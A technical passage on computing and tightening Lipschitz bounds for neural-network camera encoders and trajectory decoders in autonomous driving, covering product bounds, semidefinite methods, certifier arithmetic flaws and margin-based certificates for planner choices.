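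Other encoders estimate the depth at each image position as a list of probabilities, and multiply the features by these probabilities to spread them along the line of sight. Both factors depend on the image, and a product of two varying quantities generally has no global Lipschitz constant. But if the feature vector at each position has norm at most C, and L_f and L_d bound the Lipschitz constants of the features and the depth probabilities, the product's constant is at most L_f + C · L_d. Adding up to m of the resulting values into one cell multiplies this bound by √m.

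### The product for a real encoder

Delattre and colleagues list the norms of all 20 convolutions in a ResNet-18 trained on a large collection of photographs. The network has four stages of two residual blocks each. In the first block of stages 2, 3 and 4, a small convolution replaces the copy of the input, so its norm replaces the 1 in the block's bound.

| Part | Calculation | Factor |
|---|---|---|
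| First convolution, max-pooling | 15.91 × 2 | 31.8 |
| Stage 1 | (1 + 6.00 × 5.34) × (1 + 7.00 × 3.82) | 917 |
| Stage 2 | (1.91 + 4.71 × 5.72) × (1 + 4.39 × 4.89) | 648 |
| Stage 3 | (1.21 + 7.39 × 6.58) × (1 + 6.36 × 7.68) | 2,484 |
| Stage 4 | (2.05 + 9.99 × 9.09) × (1 + 17.60 × 7.48) | 12,318 |

The product is about 6 × 10¹⁴. It illustrates the scale of the problem but is not a certificate, because the listed norms leave out batch normalisation and the correction for zero padding. If a decoder could tolerate a feature change of length 1, the certified radius would be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, far smaller than the 0.004 perturbation from changing one pixel value by a single step out of 255.

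Less accurate layer norms make the whole-network bound much looser. Delattre and colleagues computed whole-network bounds with several methods and divided each by the bound from 100 rounds of power iteration. For ResNet-18, Gram iteration gave a ratio of 1.47, while two methods from 2021 gave 88 and 3 × 10¹⁰. For ResNet-152, which has many more layers, the three ratios were 1.92, 84,000 and 3 × 10⁹⁶.

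### Why the product is loose

Even exact layer norms can give a poor bound. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons and two outputs, and the weight matrices

W₁ = diag(3, 0.5) and W₂ = diag(0.5, 3).

The spectral norm of each matrix is 3, so the product bound is 9. But the first input is multiplied by 3 and then by 0.5, and the second by 0.5 and then by 3. Each output is 1.5 times its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, so the true constant is 1.5.

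Multiplying the norms gives a bound six times too large because it treats the direction the first layer stretches most as the direction the second layer also stretches most. Here the second layer shrinks that direction. Computing the norms more precisely does not help, because they measure how much each layer can stretch its input but not in which direction.

ReLU is a second source of looseness in the bound. Suppose one hidden neuron computes ReLU(x), another computes ReLU(−x), and the output is their sum, |x|. Each layer has norm √2, so the product bound is 2, but the true Lipschitz constant is 1. The bound is too large because multiplying the norms ignores the fact that the two neurons are never active together.

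These gaps multiply with depth. If we chain five copies of the two-neuron network, the product bound is 9⁵ = 59,049 and the true constant is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. With ten copies, the figures are about 3.5 billion and 58. Even if each layer loosens the bound by a factor of only 1.5, the bound for twenty layers is more than 3,000 times too large. Semidefinite programming can remove part of this gap by analysing neighbouring layers together, but it requires much more computation.

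### Attention

Transformer encoders cut the image into patches and represent each patch by a list of numbers called a token. The panorama of 256 by 1,024 pixels gives 1,024 tokens when the patches are 16 by 16 pixels. In a self-attention layer, each token's output is a weighted average over all the tokens. A softmax function computes the weights from dot products between tokens, making them positive numbers that sum to 1.

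The tokens therefore enter the calculation twice, once as the things to be averaged and once in the weights. Consider three tokens of one number each, with values 0, R and −R, and set all the learned matrices to 1. The first token gives equal weight to all three, so its output is 0. If we raise it slightly, its weights tilt towards R and away from −R, and the output starts to rise at a rate of

(1 + 2R²) / 3.

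The rate is 1 for R = 1, 67 for R = 10, and 6,667 for R = 100. Since R has no upper limit, no finite constant bounds the rate for all inputs.

Pixel values have limits, however, so the tokens computed from them do too. If every token has a length of at most R, the constant is finite. Luo and colleagues quote a bound by Castin and colleagues from 2024 for one attention head with n tokens:

√3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖² R⁴ (4n + 1) + n),

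where V is the matrix applied to the tokens before averaging and A combines the two matrices used in the dot products. With both norms equal to 1 and 1,024 tokens, the bound is 124 for R = 1 and about 11,000 for R = 10. The n on its own under the root has a simple cause. If all 1,024 tokens put their full weight on the same patch, a change in that patch appears in 1,024 outputs, and the distance grows by √1024 = 32.

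Many transformers normalise each token before attention by subtracting its mean and dividing by √(variance + ε), so R is the same for every image. If we ignore the learned scales, a normalised token of 256 numbers has a length of at most 16. But where a token's numbers are nearly equal, the normalisation itself can have a slope of up to 1/√ε, which is 316 for a typical ε of 0.00001. With R = 16, the attention bound is about 28,000, and multiplying it by the normalisation's 316 gives a bound of nearly 9 million for one layer.

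A result from 2025 by Yudin and colleagues, which Luo and colleagues also quote, is more promising for image encoders because it depends on where the layer is actually attending. It bounds the constant of one head by

‖V‖ · (‖P‖ + 2‖x‖² ‖A‖ · J),

where x is the matrix of tokens, P is the table of attention weights and J measures how easily the most sensitive row of weights can shift. If a token spreads its attention evenly over n patches, its contribution to J is 1/n. If it divides its attention equally between two patches, the contribution is 1/2, and it approaches zero when one patch takes nearly all the weight. With 1,024 tokens of length 1 and the norms of V and A equal to 1, the bound is at most 3 when all attention is even, but a single token torn between two patches can push it above 1,000.

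The formula bounds the slope only at the image that x and P come from, but a certificate needs the largest value over all images in the budget. Finding that value requires a bound on how much the attention weights can change within the budget. In deeper layers, the tokens also depend on all the layers before them.

### Certificates broken by arithmetic

A certifier's code can be wrong even when the theorem behind it is correct. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports three flaws in the certifier that Leino and colleagues released with a well-known method for training robust classifiers. Each flaw could produce false certificates.

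The most striking error was in the power iteration. To avoid dividing by zero when rescaling a vector, the program added 10⁻⁹ to the vector's length. This has a negligible effect on a vector of ordinary length. But if the weights in a layer's matrix W are around 10⁻⁵, multiplying by W and its transpose gives a vector of length about 10⁻¹⁰, a tenth of the added term. The vector then shrinks in every round, and the estimated norm comes out too low.

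To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on MNIST, a standard set of small handwritten-digit images, then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. These changes cancel, so the network was as vulnerable as before. But the certifier reported that 98.42 percent of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified and certified at a Euclidean radius of 1.58. Attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the certified images.

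The second flaw was that the program skipped any score equal to the top one, when it was meant to compare the top score with every other score. If all the scores were equal, it had nothing to compare and certified the image at any radius, even though the smallest change can alter the decision when scores are tied. An attacker who knows the weights can search for such an image. The third flaw appeared with weights near 10⁻³⁸, where the Lipschitz constant was rounded to zero and the program certified everything.

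Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement and proved its code correct with a program verifier. It uses exact fractions and Gram iteration, and adds the error from every rounded number to the bound. On an MNIST network trained for robustness, it certified 95.74 percent of test images at radius 0.3, slightly fewer than the flawed program's 95.76 percent. Computing the norms took 17 minutes for this network and 19 hours for a classifier of small colour photographs. Murray later ran the main multiplications in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic and bounded the rounding error, which cut the 19 hours to under 20 seconds.

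The proof also assumes that the network itself computes with exact numbers, but the deployed network rounds after every operation. Murray showed that this rounding can invalidate even the verified certifier's guarantees. He added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled it in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, and biases do not affect the Lipschitz constant. But 32-bit numbers near one million are spaced 0.06 apart, so the large bias erases small differences between scores. The certifier still approved 9,549 test images at radius 0.3, and for 24 of them Murray found another image within the radius that the network classified differently.

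The danger is smaller for networks that nobody has tampered with. On three normally trained models, the same search found no false certificate at the standard radii. A different search found some, but only at radii of about 0.000002 or less.

Murray's remedy is to require the margin to exceed L · ε plus a bound on the rounding error, both at the image itself and everywhere within the budget. For MNIST, this lowers the certified share only from 95.74 to 95.50 percent. For the colour photographs, the share falls from 46 to 19 percent, or to 33 percent if the program also measures the rounding error by running the network in 64-bit arithmetic. With 16-bit arithmetic the method certifies nothing, which matters for any driving computer that runs its networks at reduced precision.

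### Tests for a bound

A few quick tests would have caught most of the errors described above. Failing any of them shows that something is wrong, but a certifier that passes them all may still be unsound.

| Test | Correct result | Errors it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Run power iteration through the model's own convolution code, and Gram iteration on its filters | Power iteration gives the lower number, and the two nearly agree | Rearranged filters, wrong padding, missing rescaling |
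| Halve one layer's weights and biases and double the next layer's weights, many times over | The product stays the same | Constants added to avoid division by zero |
| Run the two-neuron network | The product bound is 9 | Layers left out or combined wrongly |
| Submit an image that gives equal scores | No certificate | Mishandled ties |
| Divide output distance by input distance for many pairs of images, including attacked ones | Never more than L | Missing factors from normalisation, GELU or residual blocks |
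| Attack certified images on the deployed hardware, within the certified radius | Every attack fails | Any of the above, and rounding in the network |

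## Tightening the bound on a trained encoder

Distances are Euclidean unless stated otherwise. For the two-neuron network with W₁ = diag(3, 0.5) and W₂ = diag(0.5, 3), the product bound is 9, but the true constant is 1.5. Several methods close part or all of this gap using only the trained weights. They need far more computation than the product, so how useful they are for a camera encoder depends on how large a network they can handle.

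### Limits on slope

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) introduced LipSDP in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*. The method replaces each activation function with bounds on its slope. For a ReLU, the slope between any two points is between 0 and 1.

Take a network with one hidden layer and two inputs that differ by u. The values entering the hidden neurons then differ by v = W₁u, and the values leaving them by some w. Each wᵢ lies between 0 and vᵢ, so

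wᵢ(vᵢ − wᵢ) ≥ 0 for every neuron i.

Now suppose we find a number ρ and a weight tᵢ ≥ 0 for each neuron such that

ρ‖u‖² − ‖W₂w‖² ≥ 2 · Σ tᵢwᵢ(vᵢ − wᵢ)

for all u and w, including combinations the network could never produce. For differences that it does produce, the right-hand side is at least zero. The output change W₂w therefore has a length of at most √ρ · ‖u‖, and √ρ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

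Both sides are quadratic in u and w, so the condition is equivalent to a matrix inequality. If T is the diagonal matrix of the weights tᵢ, the matrix

[ −ρI, W₁ᵀT ; TW₁, W₂ᵀW₂ − 2T ],

where the semicolon starts the second row, must have no positive eigenvalue. Its entries are linear in ρ and the weights. Finding the smallest ρ is therefore a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve to its global minimum.

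For the two-neuron network we can do this by hand, because the neurons don't interact. For a neuron with incoming weight a and outgoing weight c, the condition is

ρu² − 2t·a·u·w + (2t − c²)w² ≥ 0 for all u and w.

This holds if 2t is greater than c² and ρ is at least a²t² / (2t − c²). That fraction is smallest at t = c², where it equals a²c². The first neuron has a = 3 and c = 0.5, so t = 0.25 and ρ = 2.25. The second has a = 0.5 and c = 3, so t = 9 and ρ is again 2.25. The bound is √2.25 = 1.5, which is exact.

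The version with one weight per neuron is called LipSDP-Neuron. Another version, LipSDP-Layer, takes less computation and uses a single weight t for the whole layer. The two neurons then share a compromise value, t = 4.625, and the bound rises to 4.625.

Slope limits do not always give the exact Lipschitz constant. LipSDP-Neuron gives the correct value of 1 for |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but it gives 2 for ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x and so also has constant 1. In both cases the method allows the two neurons to have slope 1 at the same time, which never happens. Their contributions would then cancel in |x| but add up to 2 in the second network.

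### An error in the original method

Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed a third version, LipSDP-Network, which can give false bounds. It adds weights for pairs of neurons and was meant to be the most accurate version. In *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) built a small tanh network that approximates a cosine, so its Lipschitz constant is about 1. For this network, LipSDP-Network allows bounds arbitrarily close to zero.

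The error is the assumption that slope limits also apply to the difference between two neurons. Suppose one ReLU's input rises from −1.5 to 0 and another's rises from 0 to 1. The first input rises by more, but only the second output changes. The difference between the output changes therefore has the opposite sign to the difference between the input changes, which the assumption rules out. Only a diagonal T, as in the other two versions, gives a valid certificate.

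### Cost

On a nine-core computer, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds to bound the Lipschitz constant of a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons. With 3,000 neurons, it took 12 minutes, about 140 times as long.

For deep networks, Fazlyab and colleagues split the network into pieces, bounded each piece and multiplied the bounds. With five-layer pieces, bounding a network with 500 layers of 100 neurons took about 12 minutes with LipSDP-Neuron and 4 minutes with LipSDP-Layer. Multiplying the bounds reintroduces the looseness of the product bound at every cut.

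That network had 50,000 hidden neurons. A ResNet-18 applied to a panorama of 256 by 1,024 pixels computes about 12 million activations.

### From a ball to an ellipsoid

In a deep network, the LipSDP matrix has one block of rows per layer, and each block is linked only to its neighbours. Some methods use this sparsity to split the matrix into smaller ones. Others work through the layers in order. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, write the calculation as a recursion. It starts with M₁ = I. For each hidden layer k, we choose a diagonal matrix Λₖ of positive weights and compute

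Mₖ₊₁ = 2Λₖ − ΛₖWₖMₖ⁻¹WₖᵀΛₖ.

The weights must be small enough to keep every Mₖ₊₁ positive definite. The bound is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of WM⁻¹Wᵀ, where W is the output layer's weight matrix and M is the last matrix in the recursion.

The matrices have a geometric meaning. If the input changes by at most 1, the resulting change w after layer k satisfies wᵀMₖ₊₁w ≤ 1, which describes an ellipsoid. The product bound keeps only the radius of a ball, while the recursion also records the directions in which the change can be large or small. For the two-neuron network, the methods compare as follows:

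| Method | Half-axes after the first layer | Final bound |
|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 3 and 3 | 9 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 3 and 2.14 | 6.41 |
| LipSDP-Layer | 9.25 and 1.54 | 4.625 |
| ECLipsE-GC, LipSDP-Neuron | 3 and 0.5 | 1.5 |

LipSDP-Layer allows a very long ellipse because the second layer halves lengths along the ellipse's long axis. ECLipsE-Fast, a method from 2024, gives every neuron in a layer the same weight, using a formula that does not depend on the next layer. ECLipsE-GC, one of Syed and Hu's alternatives, sets each neuron's weight from a row sum of the matrix WₖMₖ⁻¹Wₖᵀ. This gives the exact result here because the matrix is diagonal, but the matrix is rarely diagonal in a real network.

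Syed and Hu's gains on larger networks were modest. For a randomly generated network with 100 layers of 100 neurons, ECLipsE-GC lowered the bound from 74.6 to 67.6. On trained MNIST classifiers, a different formula did best, lowering the ECLipsE-Fast bound by 3 to 8 percent. The best formula varies by network, but each gives a valid bound, so we can compute them all and keep the lowest.

The recursion is also fairly tolerant of errors in the intermediate norms. ECLipsE-Fast divides 1 by an estimated norm to get each weight, but any numerator below 2 would also be valid, so power iteration can underestimate these norms slightly without invalidating the proof. The final norm, however, needs a true upper bound, for example from Gram iteration.

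### Tightness and time compared

Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, tested these methods on random networks with five inputs and two outputs. The table shows results for a ReLU network with 800 hidden neurons and an ELU network with 6,000 (ELU is a smooth relative of ReLU). The two local methods give bounds only for inputs within distance 1 of a chosen point.

| Method | 20 layers of 40 neurons | 60 layers of 100 neurons |
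|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 5,187 | 4.9 × 10¹² |
| LipSDP-Neuron | 3.19 in 51 s | 5,743 in 16 min (split) |
| LipSDP-Layer | 10.9 in 32 s | 94,285 in 3 min (split) |
| ECLipsE | 10.6 in 23 s | 12,623 in 9 min |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 50.8 in 0.03 s | 2.4 million in 0.3 s |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local, most accurate version | 0.17 in 32 s | 6,496 in 18 min |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local, closed form | 42.8 in 0.3 s | 2.2 million in 2 s |

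ECLipsE solves a small semidefinite program for each layer, using information from that layer and the next. The bound loosens because each layer's weights in the matrix inequality are fixed before layers beyond the next are considered, though splitting the large inequality into smaller ones is itself exact. On the larger network, fixing the weights early loosened the bound more than splitting LipSDP into ten-layer pieces did.

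Even the fastest recursion gives a bound two million times smaller than the product bound on the larger network. But random weight matrices rarely stretch the same directions, so every method in the table except the product bound probably looks better on these networks than it would on trained ones. A bound of 5,743 would also be far too large for most certificates.

Another approach keeps the LipSDP problem whole but recasts it as an eigenvalue problem with the same optimal bound. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) describes one such method, EP-LipSDP. In Xu and Sivaranjani's tests, a program of this kind called LipDiff lowered the smaller network's bound only from 5,187 to 5,008, and its result was worse than the product bound on most of the large networks.

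A numerical solver's approximate solution may slightly violate the matrix inequality, which leaves the bound unproven. Xu and Sivaranjani's program therefore checks each layer's solution and uses a closed-form solution instead if the check fails. A rigorous certificate would also require a bound on the rounding error in that check.

### Convolutional encoders

Fazlyab and colleagues point out that a convolution can be written as a large dense layer, so LipSDP applies in principle. For the panorama, the first convolution of a ResNet-18 has 4.2 million outputs, so the matrix M for that layer would have as many rows and columns. Storing it in 32-bit numbers would take about 70 terabytes.

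The 2024 method of Pauli and colleagues describes the sliding filter as a system that moves across the image step by step, much as control engineers describe a process that moves through time. The matrix inequality then concerns the filter instead of the whole image, so the layer doesn't have to be written out. The method also covers strides, pooling and residual blocks, which most encoders use.

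Wide layers remain a problem for this method. It matched LipSDP-Neuron's bounds on all twenty of Xu and Sivaranjani's smaller dense networks. On their larger ones, it handled layers of 60 neurons but almost always exceeded the one-hour limit at 80. ResNet-18 is much wider, with up to 512 channels in its convolutions.

### Local constants

For images near a recorded frame, many ReLUs cannot switch between active and inactive. Suppose a ReLU's input is 2 for the recorded frame and can change by at most 0.5 within the perturbation budget. The input stays positive, so the slope is exactly 1. If the input is −2, the slope is exactly 0. The bound has to allow the full range of slopes from 0 to 1 only for neurons whose possible inputs include zero.

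This removes the error in the bound for ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). For x between 1 and 3, the first neuron is always on and the second always off, so the local constant is 1. If no neuron in a layer can switch, the layer is linear and we can multiply its matrix with the next layer's. The norm of the combined matrix accounts exactly for how the directions in which the two matrices stretch their inputs line up.

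Xu and Sivaranjani find the ranges during the recursion. Before processing a layer, the program uses the current ellipsoid to bound the Lipschitz constant from the input to each neuron. It multiplies this bound by the radius of the region to get the neuron's range, then narrows the slope limits accordingly.

The table shows the result for a random network with 5 layers of 128 neurons. The product bound is 67.0, and the slope at the centre of the region is 0.235.

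| Radius of the region | Most accurate version | Closed form |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 | 23.0 |
| 1 | 9.18 | 20.7 |
| 1/5 | 1.61 | 15.2 |
| 1/25 | 0.946 | 11.5 |
| 1/125 | 0.304 | 10.9 |
| 1/625 | 0.235 | 10.3 |

At the smallest radius, the more accurate bound equals the slope at the centre to three decimal places, so it can hardly be tightened further. The closed-form bound stays far above it because its formula requires every slope range to have zero at one end. A neuron that is certainly on, with a slope of exactly 1, must therefore be given the range from 0 to 1.

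The change is more abrupt in deeper networks. For a similar network with 30 layers, the bound falls from about 85,000 at radius 1/5 to 0.009 at radius 1/25. Wide ranges in the early layers leave many neurons undecided, which in turn widens the ranges and leaves more neurons undecided in later layers.

The gain on a trained network was smaller. For an MNIST classifier with three hidden layers, the local bounds gave certified radii 6.1 times larger on average than the product bound did.

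For a camera encoder, the region may be too large. Covering the budget of 8/255 per value on the panorama requires a ball of radius 27.8, and even 1/255 requires a radius of 3.5.

### Bounding the Jacobian

With the maximum norm, we can bound the Jacobian more directly, because we can track the box of allowed pixel values instead of enclosing it in a ball. The Jacobian is the matrix of slopes of every output with respect to every input. For a network with one output, the local Lipschitz constant in the maximum norm is the largest sum of absolute slopes at any point in the box.

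Bound propagation first finds each neuron's range, and from that the limits on its slope. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) then bounds the Jacobian from the last layer backwards, combining each layer's weights and slope limits with the bounds already found for the layers after it.

Near the point (1, 0.5), both neurons in y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) stay on if each input changes by at most 0.2. The slopes are then 1 − 1 = 0 for x₁ and 1 + 1 = 2 for x₂, so the Lipschitz constant is 0 + 2 = 2. If each input can change by 0.3, the second neuron may switch off. With s as its slope, the slopes of y are 1 − s and 1 + s. Bounding them separately gives maximums of 1 and 2, and so a bound of 3. But both depend on the same s and always add up to 2, so the constant is still 2.

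Linear bounds, which are functions of the input instead of fixed numbers, can preserve some of these connections. Branch and bound also helps, by splitting the problem into cases. The slopes add up to 2 whether the second neuron is on or off, so the bound drops from 3 to 2. Each undecided neuron can double the number of cases. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) reports that a 2022 method combining Jacobian bounds and branching comes close to the tightness of exact integer programming on networks too large for integer programming.

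These techniques work best in small regions. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) notes that bound propagation becomes uninformative when the region is large, because nearly every neuron may switch.

### Quoting a local bound as global

With a margin of 1, the certified radius for the 30-layer network is 0.04, because its Lipschitz bound of 0.009 holds only within 0.04 of the centre. If the bound held everywhere, the certified radius would be 1 / (√2 × 0.009), or about 79.

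The largest local bound over a set of test frames isn't a global bound, because the encoder may be much steeper at a frame outside the set. To certify the model on the road, the car would have to compute a new bound for every frame, many times a second, but the accurate local methods take minutes even on networks much smaller than a camera encoder.

### Two copies of the network

Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, bound the output change for every input at once. They consider two copies of a ReLU network, whose inputs may be any pair in the domain that differ by at most δ in the maximum norm, and seek the largest difference ε between the outputs.

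An integer program can solve this exactly, using a binary variable for whether each ReLU is on, but the solving time can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Wang and colleagues therefore split the network into short groups of consecutive layers and replace most ReLUs with linear bounds.

Their small example has two inputs between −1 and 1, and δ = 0.1:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 0.5x₂), h₂ = ReLU(−0.5x₁ + x₂), y = ReLU(h₁ − h₂).

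The most y can change is exactly 0.2 in either direction. With all neurons on, h₁ − h₂ equals 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, so raising x₁ by 0.1 and lowering x₂ by 0.1 raises y by 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.2.

The basic encoding links the two copies only at the input and the output. If we split the network after the hidden layer, analyzing the first part shows that h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1.5 in each copy, but not that the two copies have similar values. One copy could then output 0 and the other 1.5, so the bound on the change is 1.5, which is 7.5 times too wide.

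The interleaved encoding adds a variable at every neuron for the difference between the copies. The value entering each ReLU can change by at most 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so h₁ and h₂ each change by at most 0.15 and y by at most 0.3. This bound is 1.5 times the true maximum because the split ignores that h₁ can't rise by 0.15 while h₂ falls by 0.15. The first change requires both inputs to rise, but the second requires x₂ to fall.

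Keeping the whole network together and using linear bounds for the ReLUs gives 0.275. For the basic encoding, linear bounds are even worse than the split, at 10.9 times the exact width.

In this example, the interleaved split is no better than a product bound in the maximum norm. The largest row sums of absolute weights are 1.5 and 2, so the product bound is also 1.5 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.3. On larger networks, the method gives a tighter bound than the product bound because it treats two or three layers together and keeps some of the ReLUs exact.

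On networks with 8 to 32 hidden neurons, the interleaved method's bounds were 13 to 40 percent above the exact values. The faster of two exact methods took 74 seconds on the 32-neuron network, and neither finished within 24 hours on one with 64 neurons. The interleaved method took 3.3 to 4.8 hours each on convolutional MNIST classifiers with 1,416 to 5,824 hidden neurons. For the largest classifier, with a perturbation budget of 2/255, the method gave an upper bound of 1.52 on the change in one output score. An attack found a change of 0.52, so the true maximum is between 0.52 and 1.52. Wang and colleagues also applied the method to a small camera network in a cruise-control study.

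The resulting ε limits the output change for a single input budget δ, so it is not quite a Lipschitz constant. If the domain has no gaps, a change of 3δ can be split into three steps of δ, so the output changes by at most 3ε. But for a change of δ/3, the method guarantees only ε unless we run it again with that smaller budget. For an encoder, the method gives a separate limit for each feature, and the square root of the sum of their squares limits the Euclidean change in the output.

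The number of optimisation problems grows with the number of neurons. Even if the time per neuron stayed the same, 12 million activations would take about ten months on the same four-core computer.

### Estimates from below

To judge how much an upper bound could still be tightened, we also need a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, which is much easier to get. Any two different images give one, because the distance between their features divided by the distance between the images can't exceed the constant. The spectral norm of the Jacobian at a single image is also a lower bound. All the images used must lie in the region that the constant covers.

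Power iteration can estimate the norm without storing the Jacobian, which would have 786,432 columns for the panorama. It only needs to multiply vectors by the Jacobian and its transpose, and automatic differentiation, the technique used to train networks, can do both. The estimate approaches the norm from below, which is the safe direction here.

Random images may give a weak lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. In the two-neuron network, the Jacobian at (−1, −1) is zero because both neurons are off. At (1, 1) its norm is 1.5, which matches the LipSDP upper bound, so the constant is exactly 1.5. Searching for an image usually gives a better lower bound than sampling. We can adjust the image by gradient ascent to increase the Jacobian norm, or look for a perturbation within the budget that moves the features as far as possible.

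Even a good search cannot certify a bound, because it may miss a steeper place. In the one-pixel steering model, the steep stretch covers a tenth of the brightness range, so ten random samples miss it 35 percent of the time and give a constant of 1 instead of 10. An encoder has hundreds of thousands of input dimensions, which makes such a stretch easier to miss. CLEVER, a method from 2018, extrapolates from sampled gradients using extreme value statistics, but Fazlyab and colleagues note that it does not guarantee an upper bound either. They give a similar warning about SeqLip, another 2018 method, because it replaces an intractable maximisation with a greedy search that may stop below the true maximum.

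Some published lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant are not valid for every network. Fazlyab and colleagues compare their results with the norm of the product of all the weight matrices. This is a true lower bound if all activations have slope 1 at the same input, but a ReLU network may have no such input. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), the product of the matrices is 2 and the true Lipschitz constant is 1. An upper bound close to the norm of the product is therefore not necessarily tight.

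A lower estimate of the Lipschitz constant can save work by showing when a tighter upper bound won't help. Suppose the decoder tolerates a feature change of 2 and the budget has a Euclidean norm of 27.8. A certificate then needs a constant of at most 2 / 27.8, or 0.072. If the Jacobian norm at the recorded frame is 0.5, the constant is at least 0.5, so no valid upper bound can be small enough. We would have to reduce the budget, use a norm that fits it better, or retrain the encoder.

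### Choosing a method

The number of hidden neurons is only a rough measure of size, because wide layers take more computation than narrow ones. For encoders too large for the tighter methods, we can apply LipSDP to a group of narrow layers near the end and multiply the result by the product bound for the remaining layers. Lower estimates of the Lipschitz constant are practical at every size in the table.

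| Hidden neurons in the encoder | Method for the upper bound | Size and time in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 30 | Exact integer program | 32 neurons in 74 seconds |
| Up to about 3,000, dense layers | LipSDP-Neuron | 3,000 neurons in 12 minutes |
| Up to about 6,000, with convolutions and a maximum-norm budget | Interleaved twin networks | 5,824 neurons in 3.5 hours |
| Up to about 8,000, dense layers, around one frame | ECLipsE-Gen-Local | 8,400 neurons in 6 to 24 minutes |
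| Up to about 50,000, narrow dense layers | LipSDP in pieces | 50,000 neurons in 4 to 12 minutes |
| About 100,000, such as PilotNet | Product bound, with LipSDP for the narrow final layers | No test at this size |
| Millions, such as a ResNet-18 on a panorama | Product bound | Layer norms in under a second, but the bound is too loose to use |

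## From changed features to a changed trajectory

An encoder bound limits how far the features can move, but the car follows a trajectory, so we also need to know how the decoder responds to changed features. If L_E bounds the encoder's Lipschitz constant from the maximum norm to the Euclidean norm, and each pixel value changes by at most ε, then the features move by at most r = L_E · ε in Euclidean distance. The effect on the trajectory depends on whether the decoder computes a single trajectory, picks one from a list, or refines a rough one in several steps.

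In the appendix to *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi and colleagues analyse list-based and step-by-step decoders to explain why their attacks on planners succeed. Much of their mathematics is sound, but the results that seem to prove the planners vulnerable do not follow from Lipschitz continuity.

### Direct regression

*DiffusionDrive* (Liao, Chen et al., 2024) describes single-trajectory regression as the mainstream design. It starts from Transfuser, a regression planner whose planning part is a small stack of fully connected layers that runs in 0.2 milliseconds. If L_D bounds the Lipschitz constant of such a decoder, a feature change of at most r moves the trajectory by at most L_D · r. Semidefinite methods such as LipSDP may be able to compute L_D for a decoder this small, even when the encoder is far too large for them.

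Suppose L_D is 2.5 metres per unit of feature change and the tolerance is 0.5 metres. Then r can be at most 0.2, and with a budget of 8/255 the encoder's constant can be at most 6.4.

A single bound for the whole trajectory doesn't show how much each position can change. Each position has its own rows in the decoder's last weight matrix. Multiplying the bound on the last hidden layer by the norm of just those rows gives a separate bound for each position, and this is often tighter for the near positions. If the output includes headings, the norm also has to weight angles relative to distances. *VITAL* (2026), which describes a one-step planner, counts one radian as 5 metres, so a heading error of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) counts as half a metre.

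Some decoders output the steps between successive positions, and the planner adds them up, so small errors accumulate. With eight steps, the summation has a spectral norm of about 5.4, and we have to multiply the decoder's bound by that factor.

A regression decoder's output changes continuously with the features, which makes its bound simple but isn't always good for driving. If the features change gradually from a scene where the car should pass an obstacle on the left to one where it should pass on the right, the output has to move through intermediate trajectories, including one that hits the obstacle.

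### Keeping the same candidate

For a scoring head, let the head constant, L_φ, be a Lipschitz bound that holds for each candidate's score separately. A feature change of size r then moves any score by at most L_φ · r. In the worst case, the chosen candidate's score falls by that much while a competitor's rises by the same amount, so the gap shrinks by 2 · L_φ · r. If the margin is m, the choice stays the same whenever

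r < m / (2 · L_φ).

With a margin of 0.4 and a head constant of 2, the features can move by any distance less than 0.4 / 4 = 0.1. If each pixel value can change by up to 8/255, the encoder's constant from maximum norm to Euclidean norm must therefore be below 0.1 / 0.0314, or about 3.2.

This requirement is strict. For a panorama of 256 by 1,024 pixels, the last layer of a standard ResNet-34 outputs 131,072 numbers. If brightening the whole image changed each of these numbers by as much as it changed each pixel value, the encoder's constant would be at least √131,072, or about 362. The margin and head constant in this example are illustrative, because Bouzidi and colleagues report neither for the planners they attacked.

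The certificate for classifiers has √2 where this one has 2 because it uses one Lipschitz constant for the whole score vector instead of one for each score. If each of a planner's 8,192 candidate scores has a constant of 2, the vector's constant can be anywhere from 2 to 181. It reaches 181 when all the scores rise and fall together, which leaves the gaps between them unchanged. The version with one constant per score is therefore usually the better choice for long lists of candidates.

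We can do better still by bounding each gap directly, as Hein and Andriushchenko did for classifiers. If G_v is the Lipschitz constant of the gap between the chosen candidate and competitor v, and m_v is the margin between them, the choice stays the same as long as r < m_v / G_v for every v.

Suppose the head computes two scores from two features, one with weights (2, 0) and the other with weights (1.9, 0.3). The head constant is 2, so a margin of 0.4 again gives a limit of 0.1. But the gap between the scores has weights (0.1, −0.3), whose length is 0.316, and using that length instead raises the limit to 1.26. This matters for dense candidate lists, where two nearly identical trajectories usually have a tiny margin between them, because their gap constant is also tiny if the head gives them similar weights.

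### What the head constant includes

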